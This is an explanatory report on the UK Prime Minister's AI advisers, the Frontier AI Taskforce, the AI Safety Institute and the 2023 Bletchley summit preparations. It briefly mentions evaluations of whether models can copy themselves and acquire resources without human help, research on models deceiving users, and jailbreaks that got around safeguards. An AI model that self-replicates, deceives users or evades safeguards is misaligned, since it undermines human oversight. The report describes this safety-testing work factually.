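# The UK Prime Minister's AI advisers and summit envoys, 2023 to 2025

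## What kinds of post bring outside AI expertise to the Prime Minister?

Between 2023 and 2025, Prime Ministers Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer brought investors, negotiators and researchers into government to work on artificial intelligence (AI). Five people held the main posts. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Sunak had two representatives in the preparations for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. One was Jonathan Black, an official with long experience of summit negotiations. The other was Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research.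 Clifford later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Starmer's government and became Starmer's adviser on AI. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, advised Sunak on AI from inside Downing Street. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025.

People in Westminster often call such outsiders "tsars", but the word has no legal meaning. The kind of post determines in law whether a minister can simply choose someone, and whether that person can then instruct officials or approve payments.

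### No 10 and the departments

The Prime Minister works from 10 Downing Street (No 10) with a small staff of political advisers and permanent civil servants. Some of them form the Policy Unit, where each member covers a field such as health or the economy. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government runs, explains to new ministers in *Working with Number 10* that No 10 has to work mainly through the larger departments, which have the resources to develop and carry out policy. For example, a prime minister who wants a laboratory for testing AI models needs a department to fund it and hire its staff.

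The Cabinet Office, next door to No 10, helps the Prime Minister and the cabinet reach collective decisions and writes many of the rules on appointments. No 10 is technically part of the Cabinet Office, but the two are distinct organisations in practice, according to the Institute for Government's *Cabinet Office*.

The main government department for AI was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in February 2023. The Institute for Government later praised that reorganisation as a rare one with a clear logic, since it brought related policy areas together. DSIT also handled the paperwork for people whose titles named the Prime Minister. Its *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists "Prime Minister's Representative to the AI Safety Summit" among Clifford's appointments in the department. In *Matt Clifford*, a written answer to Parliament,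 the DSIT minister Feryal Clark (2025) stated that, as Starmer's adviser, Clifford would report directly to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* records the same two reporting lines for Leung.

That arrangement ended in July 2026 under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes how he divided DSIT's work among other departments, moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, and created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That office houses No 10 and the new 2026 AI Taskforce, which a prime ministerial adviser on AI supports. The adviser and the officials in charge of AI strategy now work at the centre of government, whereas Clifford and Leung had to work across No 10 and a separate department.

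### Four kinds of post

The Cabinet Office recognises five routes into government. One is to become a minister, which requires a seat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords. The table sets out the other four, but includes only those public appointments that an independent Commissioner regulates.

| Kind of post | Who appoints | Open competition? | Pay | Code of conduct | Power over staff and money |
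|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special adviser | A minister, with the Prime Minister's approval | No | Normally a salary | Special Adviser Code | None, except over other special advisers |
| Civil servant from outside | The department | Yes, with exceptions, mostly for posts of up to two years | Salary | Civil Service Code | Yes, as far as the department delegates it |
| Direct ministerial appointment | A minister, after consulting No 10 | No | Usually expenses only; a fee is possible | Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies | None; a senior civil servant holds the budget |
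| Regulated public appointment | Usually a minister | Generally yes; ministers may depart from it in exceptional cases | Varies with the post | Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies | Usually oversight through a board; the roles are non-executive |

Special advisers are temporary civil servants who may give political advice. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 bars them from authorising public spending and from managing permanent officials, but they still have influence. According to the Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution*, their code of conduct lets them pass on a minister's instructions, ask officials for papers and data, and comment on advice before it reaches the minister, so long as they do not suppress or replace it. They lose the job when their minister leaves office, unless a new minister reappoints them.

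A department can also hire an outsider as an ordinary civil servant. Open competition is the norm, but officials can skip it for an urgent or short-term need, for a secondment, or for highly specialist skills that the service lacks. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, must approve such exceptions at director level and above. They are common. Georgia Gould (2025), in *Prime Minister*, another written answer, put the total at over 9,000 in the year to March 2023. Formally it is officials who decide. In practice ministers sometimes ask them to use an exception for a particular person, as the Institute for Government notes in *How can ministers bring external support into departments?*

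A direct ministerial appointment suits someone who will not give up an outside career. The appointee holds a public office without a contract of employment and can do the work in a few days a month. Clifford was to work one day a week, unpaid, as Starmer's adviser. Hogarth's last term as chair of AISI required ten days a year. Appointees can be paid if the department's most senior official agrees. Abena Oppong-Asare (2025), in *Prime Minister*, told Parliament that Starmer's education adviser, Oli de Botton, held a paid direct appointment.

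Ministers have used direct appointments to put people in charge of whole teams, such as Kate Bingham, who chaired the vaccine taskforce in 2020, and later Hogarth. But ministers may not delegate executive power to a direct appointee. A senior civil servant, called the sponsor in the rules, holds the budget and manages any staff. Someone in Hogarth's position could set a direction and persuade people to join, but another person had to sign the contracts.

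### The rules on direct appointments, 2022 to 2026

When Hogarth and Clifford took up their first posts in 2023, the public rules on direct appointments were three paragraphs long. *Direct appointments*, a UK government policy paper of 31 May 2022, describes a direct appointment as a ministerial appointment to a non-statutory office, usually short-term and advisory. Holders had to follow the Seven Principles of Public Life, the general ethical standard for public office, and the code for board members. Departments had to make sure that somebody had considered any actual, potential or reasonably perceived conflict of interest, and appointees declared their interests in confidence. The paper set no time limit, listed no checks and did not require departments to announce appointments.

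Officials had fuller instructions in an internal desk note of June 2022, which the government did not publish. In July 2023, a month after Hogarth's appointment, ministers promised that departments would issue annual lists of direct appointments and that the Cabinet Office would publish its guidance. Neither the lists nor the guidance had appeared when the Institute for Government reviewed the matter after Labour won the July 2024 election.

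A second desk note replaced the first on 27 June 2024, a week before that election. It too was internal, but the government later agreed to place a copy in the House of Commons Library. Under the UK government's *Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2024), an appointment went through these steps:

1. Officials advised the minister in writing on why a direct appointment was better than the alternatives, such as an open competition or a contract for services, and on the risks.
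2. The minister settled what the role was for and what skills it needed, chose a way of searching, and named a preferred candidate. The relevant Secretary of State and No 10 had to be consulted before any announcement.
3. The department ran due diligence checks and considered conflicts of interest. If the senior sponsor, or in high-profile cases the Permanent Secretary (the department's top official), was not content that no actual conflict existed and that mitigations dealt with any perceived one, the appointment was not to proceed.
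4. Once the minister had confirmed the choice, the appointee completed a formal declaration of interests, with an update every year, and received a letter of engagement.
5. The department announced the appointment and its terms of reference, generally at the time it was made.

The term was usually to be less than 18 months, with an extension of up to 18 more. Anything longer needed a specific justification.

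One weakness is that the formal declaration came only after the minister had confirmed the appointment. Officials had to look for conflicts before that, but the note did not require them to have a completed form when they did.

Nick Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament in *Ministers* that the government published its guidance for departments for the first time on 30 October 2025. The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments*, as amended on 16 January 2026, keeps the same time limits but requires earlier checks, which vary with the risk. Officials sort each role into one of two tiers. A role belongs in Tier 1, the higher-risk group, if, for example, it concerns a high-profile or controversial policy area or sits unusually close to ministerial decisions. An AI adviser to the Prime Minister would meet both criteria.

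For Tier 1 candidates, the department searches open sources, obtains a formal declaration of interests, and holds an interview about conflicts and reputational risk, keeping a record of it. The Permanent Secretary then sends the Secretary of State a written assessment of the risks and confirms that officials have followed the process. The minister decides only after this. Tier 2 candidates can skip the interview but must still declare their interests before appointment. Officials must also warn ministers about any duties that might look "executive or quasi-executive". The 2024 note did not include this requirement, which bears directly on posts like Hogarth's. On publication, departments must now give the expected end date, the time commitment and any pay, as well as the terms of reference.

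The January text was unclear about when security vetting should happen. Departments were to complete it after appointment but before the person started work, yet they were also generally to delay the announcement until it was finished. The Cabinet Office clarified this in June 2026. The new version of the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* requires any necessary vetting to be complete before a department confirms or announces the appointment. Every appointment must also be listed on a central government web page, with exemptions for sensitive cases. The time limits and the two tiers are unchanged, but the Cabinet Office now describes suitable roles as "non-recurring". A standing post of AI adviser, which each prime minister refills when the last holder leaves, does not fit that description well.

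It is less certain how well departments follow the publication rules. The central page went live in December 2025 (Thomas-Symonds, 2026, *Ministers*). When an MP or peer asked in May 2026 how many current appointees were missing from it, Thomas-Symonds replied that publication was a matter for each department (2026, *Public Appointments*). DSIT had already made errors in its own record-keeping. In a written answer on 18 December 2025, the DSIT minister Ian Murray listed Clifford as a current adviser and gave a start date a year too early (2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). Clifford had left at the end of July (Tevye Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

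### Who held what, and under which rules

None of the five took up a post between 2023 and 2025 under the published guidance. The May 2022 paper and the unpublished June 2022 note governed the direct appointments of 2023. The June 2024 note covered Clifford's work on the Action Plan, his post as Starmer's adviser, and Hogarth's renewals in December 2024 and February 2025. It was still in force when Leung became adviser in August 2025, and would have applied to her if hers was a direct appointment.

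Hogarth's dates fit the time limits. In DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, his first term runs from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024, exactly 18 months, which suggests that the 2022 note already set the same limit. (Elsewhere on the page, DSIT dates his appointment to 14 June.) His three terms totalled just under 30 months, within the maximum of 36. DSIT also disclosed more about the two men's interests than the 2022 paper required, publishing a register for each with the conditions it had agreed with them.

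The legal type of post is clear in only some cases. Murray's list includes Hogarth's final term and Clifford's two posts of 2024 and 2025 as direct ministerial appointments. DSIT's registers apply the code for board members to Hogarth's earlier terms and Clifford's summit role, which suggests that these were also direct ministerial appointments but doesn't prove it. Murray's list doesn't settle these cases because its section on appointments before July 2024 is incomplete.

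The list does not include Black, de Zoete or Leung. Leung was in post when Murray answered, but she could still have been a direct appointee, because the list covers only DSIT and a prime minister can make direct appointments through No 10. Starmer did so for two advisers on business and energy, as Thomas-Symonds (2026) confirmed in *Hannah Bronwin*. Leung split her time between advising Starmer and her existing job at AISI, so she may instead have been a civil servant with an extra duty.

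The type of post de Zoete held is just as unclear. He served Sunak until July 2024, when Sunak left office, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. A special adviser would have had to leave then, but a new prime minister could also have ended a direct appointment. His return in March 2026 is easier to classify because Sam Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, identified the new job as a civil service one. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete* gives the dates of that job and his move to AISI.

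| Person | Title and dates | Legal kind of post |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, then of AISI, June 2023 to 9 December 2025 | Direct ministerial appointment from February 2025; earlier terms probably the same |
| Matt Clifford | Prime Minister's representative, 1 August to 2 November 2023; AISI advisory board member from 3 November 2023; lead on the Action Plan, 22 July to 3 September 2024; Prime Minister's AI adviser, 13 January to end of July 2025 | Direct ministerial appointment for the Action Plan and adviser posts; not documented for the two 2023 posts |
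| Jonathan Black | Prime Minister's representative for the summit of November 2023 | Not documented |
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's AI adviser, 2023 to July 2024; investment and AI adviser in DSIT, March to August 2026; then director of AISI | Not documented for the post under Sunak; civil servant in DSIT |
| Jade Leung | Prime Minister's AI adviser, August 2025 to September 2026 | Not documented |

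## What did the chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce do?

In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large data sets. The announcement dealt mostly with economic strength. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capability in the technology and to adopt safe models widely, and they expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

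Matt Clifford helped set up the Taskforce. By early June 2023 the press was describing him as Sunak's adviser on its development, although the first AI post DSIT's register lists for him began only on 1 August. Henry de Zoete also played a key part in founding what became AISI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). They had little expertise inside DSIT to build on. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted one frontier AI researcher among the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants in June 2023. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field.

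### Hogarth's appointment and remit

The government announced Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June 2023, in the press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He had co-founded Songkick, a concert-listings start-up, and the venture capital firm Plural. He was also a visiting professor at University College London and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He said he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, Tech Monitor reported. He agreed to give up the holdings that conflicted with the job.

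Hogarth had publicly criticised the companies he was about to deal with. In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published his essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He argued that a few companies were racing to build one without democratic oversight and without knowing how to make it safe. He wanted governments to intervene, and suggested confining attempts to build God-like AI to a highly secure facility until developers could prove it safe.

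The Taskforce he chaired was to carry out safety research and help shape international standards, but also to build British capability in foundation models. Chloe Smith, the Technology Secretary at the time, said the Taskforce would help put the UK at the forefront of using AI for growth. Safety research ahead of that year's summit was still to be a key focus for the coming months, according to the press release. Hogarth went further in a call for recruits on Twitter after his appointment, describing the £100 million as money to spend on AI safety.

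### Reporting to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary

Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the Technology Secretary. According to the press release, the Taskforce would follow the model of the 2020 vaccine taskforce, with "agility and delegated authority" so that the chair and team could make decisions quickly.

A background note to the September progress report describes a more ordinary arrangement, in which the Taskforce was part of DSIT and the department's ministers answered to Parliament for its work. The department's Permanent Secretary was its accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for how a body spends public money. The Treasury applied the same spending controls to the Taskforce as to the rest of DSIT. DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving government covered all Taskforce appointments.

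None of this gave Hogarth a budget he could approve himself, which is consistent with the ban on delegating executive power to a direct appointee. The "delegated authority" in the press release probably belonged to the team's officials. Neither the release nor the progress report gives the amount they could spend without Treasury approval.

The link to Sunak also helped the Taskforce get things that DSIT could not supply alone. Sunak let a senior member of his private office leave to run the team, and he announced in person that leading AI companies had promised access to their models. No 10's data science team, 10DS, worked with the Taskforce on computing. A chair who reported only to a departmental minister could have asked for the same help, but would probably have waited longer for it.

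Hogarth's main task in recruitment was to persuade people to join. Hogarth (2024) recalls in *AI Safety Institute* that when he and Rajkumar were hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024.

In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because salaries in the field had risen so sharply. Hogarth appealed to their sense of mission instead, and offered them a place on the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

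The Taskforce let some recruits keep their other jobs. Yarin Gal, its first research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways of governing technology, came on secondment. These arrangements brought in well-known researchers within weeks, but some did not stay long. Krueger went back to academic work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, joined in October 2023. By February she and AISI had agreed to find other ways of collaborating, partly so she could concentrate on her other projects.

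### The chair and the director

Ollie Ilott, a civil servant, ran the team as its director. Hogarth announced Ilott's arrival in the September report. He had led the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Ilott had also led teams in the Brexit negotiations.

Hogarth wrote that Ilott was known across government for recruiting and shaping teams, and credited him with "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves was the army engineer who organised the Manhattan Project, while J. Robert Oppenheimer led the scientists at Los Alamos. Hogarth and Ilott divided their work in roughly the same way. Ilott led the civil servants, while Hogarth set the direction, looked for scientists and outside partners, met AI companies (including on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn) and reported to the public.

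Ilott stayed for about two years. He was promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT in August 2025, and his responsibilities there included AISI, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. Adam Beaumont, previously head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him at AISI, Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and de Zoete succeeded him. That month the government chose Ilott to lead the 2026 AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

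### What the team built, June 2023 to May 2024

Hogarth compared his progress reports to the updates start-ups send their investors. The government published his two 2023 reports as "independent reports", although he was writing about his own team. They remain the main source for what the Taskforce did before the summit, so most of the figures below are his.

| | June 2023 | 7 September 2023 | 30 October 2023 | February 2024 | May 2024 |
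|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined experience in frontier AI | 3 years | Over 50 years | 150 years | 168 years | Not given |
| Technical researchers | 1 | Not given | Not given | 23 | Over 30 |
| Partner organisations | Not given | 4, with 2 more in discussion | 11 | Over 20 | Not given |
| Access to company models | Promised | Promised | Talks continuing | Testing before release under way | At least one model tested before release |

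Hogarth asked readers to judge him by his researchers' combined experience. The total shows that DSIT could attract specialists, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had doubted a few months earlier when he said that no one in government understood the technology well enough to get it right. But it rises with each recruit, including those who stay only a few months, and it does not measure what they achieved. The February figures average about seven years per researcher, if both cover the same people. At that average, the October 2023 total of 150 years would have meant a team of around 20.

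The advisory board had seven members at the start:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science
- Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center and formerly a team leader at OpenAI
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security
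- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Clifford, as vice-chair

Three of the seven board members came from the national security side of government. Clifford was also preparing the summit for Sunak, and Hogarth described Clifford's place on the board as a way to coordinate the Taskforce and the summit.

Partner organisations supplied skills that the team lacked. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, was to assess risks just beyond the current frontier. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks. The Center for AI Safety was to connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community. By late October the partners also included RAND, Redwood Research, Gryphon Scientific and the British companies Advai and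 Faculty. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users, joined at the time of the second report, as did OpenMined, which builds tools for sharing access to data and models.

The Taskforce had to begin with the computing resources that 10DS could provide. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of the specialised chips that AI research requires. Isambard-AI did not yet exist in October 2023, so it could help with later research but not with preparations for the summit.

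Access to company models came more slowly than the first announcements suggested. The companies promised access in June 2023. In September Hogarth wrote that they had committed to "deep model access", so that his researchers would not be held back. At the end of October, two days before the summit, the team was still working with them to secure it. The companies then agreed at the summit to testing before and after release, and by February 2024, almost eight months after the original promise, AISI had started pre-release testing.

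The team's first public test was at the summit, where its researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth wrote afterwards that they aimed to ground the discussion in evidence and to show that a government could build the technical skill to evaluate AI systems.

### From taskforce to institute

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that an AI Safety Institute would continue the Taskforce's work over the longer term. The change took effect in November. Hogarth remained chair and Ilott director, and the researchers continued the same programme. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the institute's three priorities as evaluating advanced models, basic safety research,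 and exchanging information with others.

AISI's evaluations covered four areas: misuse, mainly for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on individuals and society; systems that act with little supervision; and how easily users could get round the protections companies build into their models.

By May 2024 Hogarth was reporting results as well as new hires. In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, he described tests run the month before on publicly available models. In some fields the models gave knowledge that people could use for good or harm, while in others they did poorly. Even simple "jailbreaks", meaning prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked on them. AISI also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, free for anyone to use. It announced an office in San Francisco and made Jade Leung its chief technology officer. It was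 also running the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired and 30 countries contributed to.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown a good deal since then. In June 2026 it reported £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, but it still had no legal power to make companies hand over models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They also warn that its access depends on the companies' goodwill and has been under threat. Hogarth's Taskforce began in the same position, relying on a promise the companies had made to the Prime Minister.

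### Who has chaired AISI since 2024?

Under Starmer's government, DSIT gave Hogarth a second term of two months and a third of ten months, which ended on 9 December 2025. He was working ten days a year by then, so he cannot have played much part in running AISI day to day.

It is unclear who has been chair since that date. In June 2026 AISI's website still listed Hogarth as chair, which is reasonable evidence that he stayed on, though the website may have been out of date. If he did stay, he reached the normal 36-month limit for a direct appointment that month.

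Two later announcements do not settle the question. In July 2026 Burnham's government appointed Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, to chair the 2026 AI Taskforce. The press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* shows that this body is separate from AISI. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, as Hogarth did in 2023. In September Leung became AISI's vice-chair, but the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) does not name the chair.

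### Did the remit become too narrow?

The Taskforce began with a mission to build and spread AI in Britain and ended 2023 as a safety institute. Its staff and reports show some of this shift. One of its first officials, Nate Burnikell, had the title Head of Safety, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*. The title suggests that safety was at first only one part of the work. By September 2023 Hogarth defined the whole mission as building a research team to evaluate risks at the frontier. None of his four progress reports mentions the public-service pilots that ministers had expected within six months. The closest he came was putting Stokes-Lampard on the advisory board to speak about uses of AI in places such as doctors' surgeries.

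Ministers acknowledged the new emphasis when they changed the Taskforce's name on 7 September 2023. In a statement to Parliament later that month (Parallel Parliament, 2023), they said the name "Frontier AI Taskforce" reflected its role in evaluating models. They still described the £100 million as money to help the UK adopt safe AI.

In its February 2024 report *Large language models and generative AI*, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and that Britain could miss out on the economic benefits. It wanted more attention to opportunities and nearer-term risks. It also asked ministers to explore whether the state should acquire its own language model, an idea close to the "sovereign" capability announced in April 2023.

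The government rejected the criticism, pointing to its spending on AI in healthcare, education and business, and arguing that the country could only gain the benefits of AI by dealing with the risks. Hogarth made a similar case in May 2024, describing AISI as one part of a broader strategy that included £1.5 billion for computing. This is a fair defence of the government's policy as a whole, but it does not address the narrower criticism that the Taskforce had dropped half of its original job, and that ministers had not said at the outset that they would give this work to somebody else.

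The focus changed again in February 2025, when the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A government spokesperson told SC UK that the mandate was now "crystal clear". AISI's research remained broader than the new name implied, and in June 2026 it still covered the influence of AI on people's views and how society could adapt to the technology.

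Burnham gave the other half of the original job to the 2026 AI Taskforce, which is responsible for spreading AI through public services and using it for growth.

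## What did the summit representatives do?

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak promised that Britain would host the first major international summit on AI safety. He wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation, Reuters reported in *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). On a visit to Washington that month he asked President Biden to back the idea, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The committee that vets former ministers' new jobs later called Sunak the "driving force" behind the summit in a letter about a post he took with an AI company after leaving office (UK government, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*).

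Two months after Sunak promised a summit, most of the details were still open. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), by the law firm Akin, listed what nobody outside government knew on 10 August: the date, the guest list, the summit's intended results, who in government was in charge, how it would fit with allies' work, and whether civil society groups or China would take part. That same day, just under twelve weeks before the summit, the government named Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's representatives.

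### An investor and a sherpa

Black had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and the G20, the official who settles the agenda and text of a summit before the leaders meet. He had also been a deputy national security adviser. In August 2023 he was on leave from the civil service as a fellow of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people start technology companies. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* notes that very few people from the private sector had ever held this kind of diplomatic role.

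Ministers praised the two men's experience but did not explain why the job needed both of them. The most likely reason is that the envoys had to win over companies as well as states. A G7 sherpa negotiates with other sherpas, but the most important subject at this summit was AI models that belonged to a handful of companies. An official with Black's background had no particular standing with the people who ran those companies. Clifford did, and TIME described him as on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI firms.

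The government never published a division of labour between Clifford and Black. Both had the same remit, to rally countries, companies and experts, and they issued a joint statement on their appointment, which PYMNTS reported. In a 2024 interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Clifford said he had brought a reasonable knowledge of the AI industry, but that this was a small part of what Britain discusses with any country or large company. For example, Parliament was considering the Online Safety Bill in the same months, and several technology companies disliked it, so a company talking to Clifford about model testing had other business with the government too. He said a crash course in incentives and decision-making, inside and outside the British system, would have helped him; Black had spent much of his career on those subjects.

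Clifford dealt with governments as well as companies. He went to Beijing, worked closely with the White House and the European Commission, and handed the work over to the French after the summit. TIME credits him with leading the negotiations. But most of the public detail comes from Clifford himself, so Black's share of the work was probably larger than it looks.

Clifford's dates are slightly uncertain. DSIT's register lists him in the role from 1 August to 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit. But on 8 November he told MPs that his last day would be that Friday, 10 November, and that he was about to take the Eurostar to brief the French negotiators. He said he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, so he seems to have started around the end of August. He was therefore still doing diplomatic work for the government in the week after the summit, when the register lists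 him only as a member of AISI's advisory board.

### Settling the scope

The fullest public account of the preparations comes from the 8 November hearing, where Clifford gave evidence alongside Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technology. The transcript is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

The representatives' first task was to decide what the summit was about. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the meeting, which was to take place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November:

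- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, including how to evaluate models and set standards
- examples of how safe development would let people use AI for good

Four of the summit's five objectives concern risk. The announcement narrowed the subject to dangers that the most powerful AI systems create or make significantly worse, such as easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity.

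Clifford told MPs that timing explained the choice. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment had so far produced more capable models, but neither governments nor the developers could predict what a new model would be able to do. Sunak therefore wanted governments to meet before those models came out.

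A narrow scope also made the timetable possible. The G7, the OECD and the United Nations were already discussing AI, and a general summit would have repeated their arguments with far less preparation. None of them focused on the most capable systems. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) gives this gap as one reason the early summits succeeded. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI at the time, was one of the memo's main authors, so it is partly an organiser's judgement of his own work.

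### Consulting governments, companies and researchers

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, held a roundtable with civil society groups at the end of August. Clifford and Black began formal talks with other countries and some frontier AI companies in the week of 4 September.

The United States mattered most, since most of the companies were American. Clifford said the team was in touch with the White House and the Department of Commerce every week, and then every day as the summit approached. It also spent a lot of time with the European Commission, which was still negotiating the EU's AI Act. Britain did not intend to copy the Act, and the two sides differed on the broad regulation of AI, but Clifford found them closely aligned on the safety of the most powerful models.

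DSIT held events before the summit with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK. Mian told MPs that the department got technical advice from a few specialist organisations, some of them tiny, because so little of the expertise existed elsewhere.

The companies had promised in June to give access to their models, and the Taskforce was negotiating the terms with three of them while Clifford and Black prepared the summit. Clifford described these contracts as very complex because they involved trade secrets, intellectual property and security. One term was "logging-free" access, under which a company would not use the government's test questions to develop later models. Without it, a tester's questions about a biological attack, for example, might reveal sensitive knowledge to the company.

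### Deciding who came

Just over a hundred people attended, from 28 countries, the EU, companies, universities and campaign groups. They included Kamala Harris, the US Vice-President, and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. The law firm Taylor Wessing noted that the French President and the German Chancellor did not attend.

Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an Institute for Government assessment, that some key delegates confirmed very late and that nobody could take the summit's success for granted.

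The organisers drew up a separate list of companies for the second day. They started with the seven that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House earlier in 2023. They added Mistral, a young French company, because it favoured open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The ninth was a company run by Elon Musk. Mistral's presence helped because the testing plan would have looked weaker if only companies with closed models had agreed to it.

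### The invitation to China

Inviting China caused the organisers more trouble at home than any other decision. Relations with Beijing were already poor, and police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The Independent reported that the government invited China anyway because of its strength in technology. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider and stressed the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak answered in a speech the week before the summit that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

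Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government thought early on that an international conversation about AI governance would not be credible without China. He and other members of the team then went to Beijing, where he expected resistance but found that both officials and companies wanted to talk. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented a view of the risks close to the one he knew from Western debates. They talked about models that copy themselves without human help, and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

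The government had invited China and wanted a declaration that as many countries as possible could sign. It also wanted companies to let security agencies test their unreleased models, but did not want to discuss that with Chinese officials in the room. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the solution had two layers. The global layer would be "thin", which the organisers had said from the beginning they expected, and the layer among Western countries and their partners would be thicker.

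The programme followed from this.

| Session | Who led it | Who took part | Was China there? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one: opening session and roundtables | A different chair for each roundtable | All 28 countries, the EU, companies, academics and civil society | Yes | The Bletchley Declaration |
| Day two: ministers' track | Michelle Donelan | Ministers from all 28 countries, without companies | Yes | An agreement to commission a scientific report |
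| Day two: leaders' track | Rishi Sunak | The G7, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and nine companies | No | An agreement on testing models before release |

On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's Vice Minister of Science and Technology, shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, and China signed the declaration. On Thursday, the second day, Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and officials declined to say why. On Friday, however, China's science ministry announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

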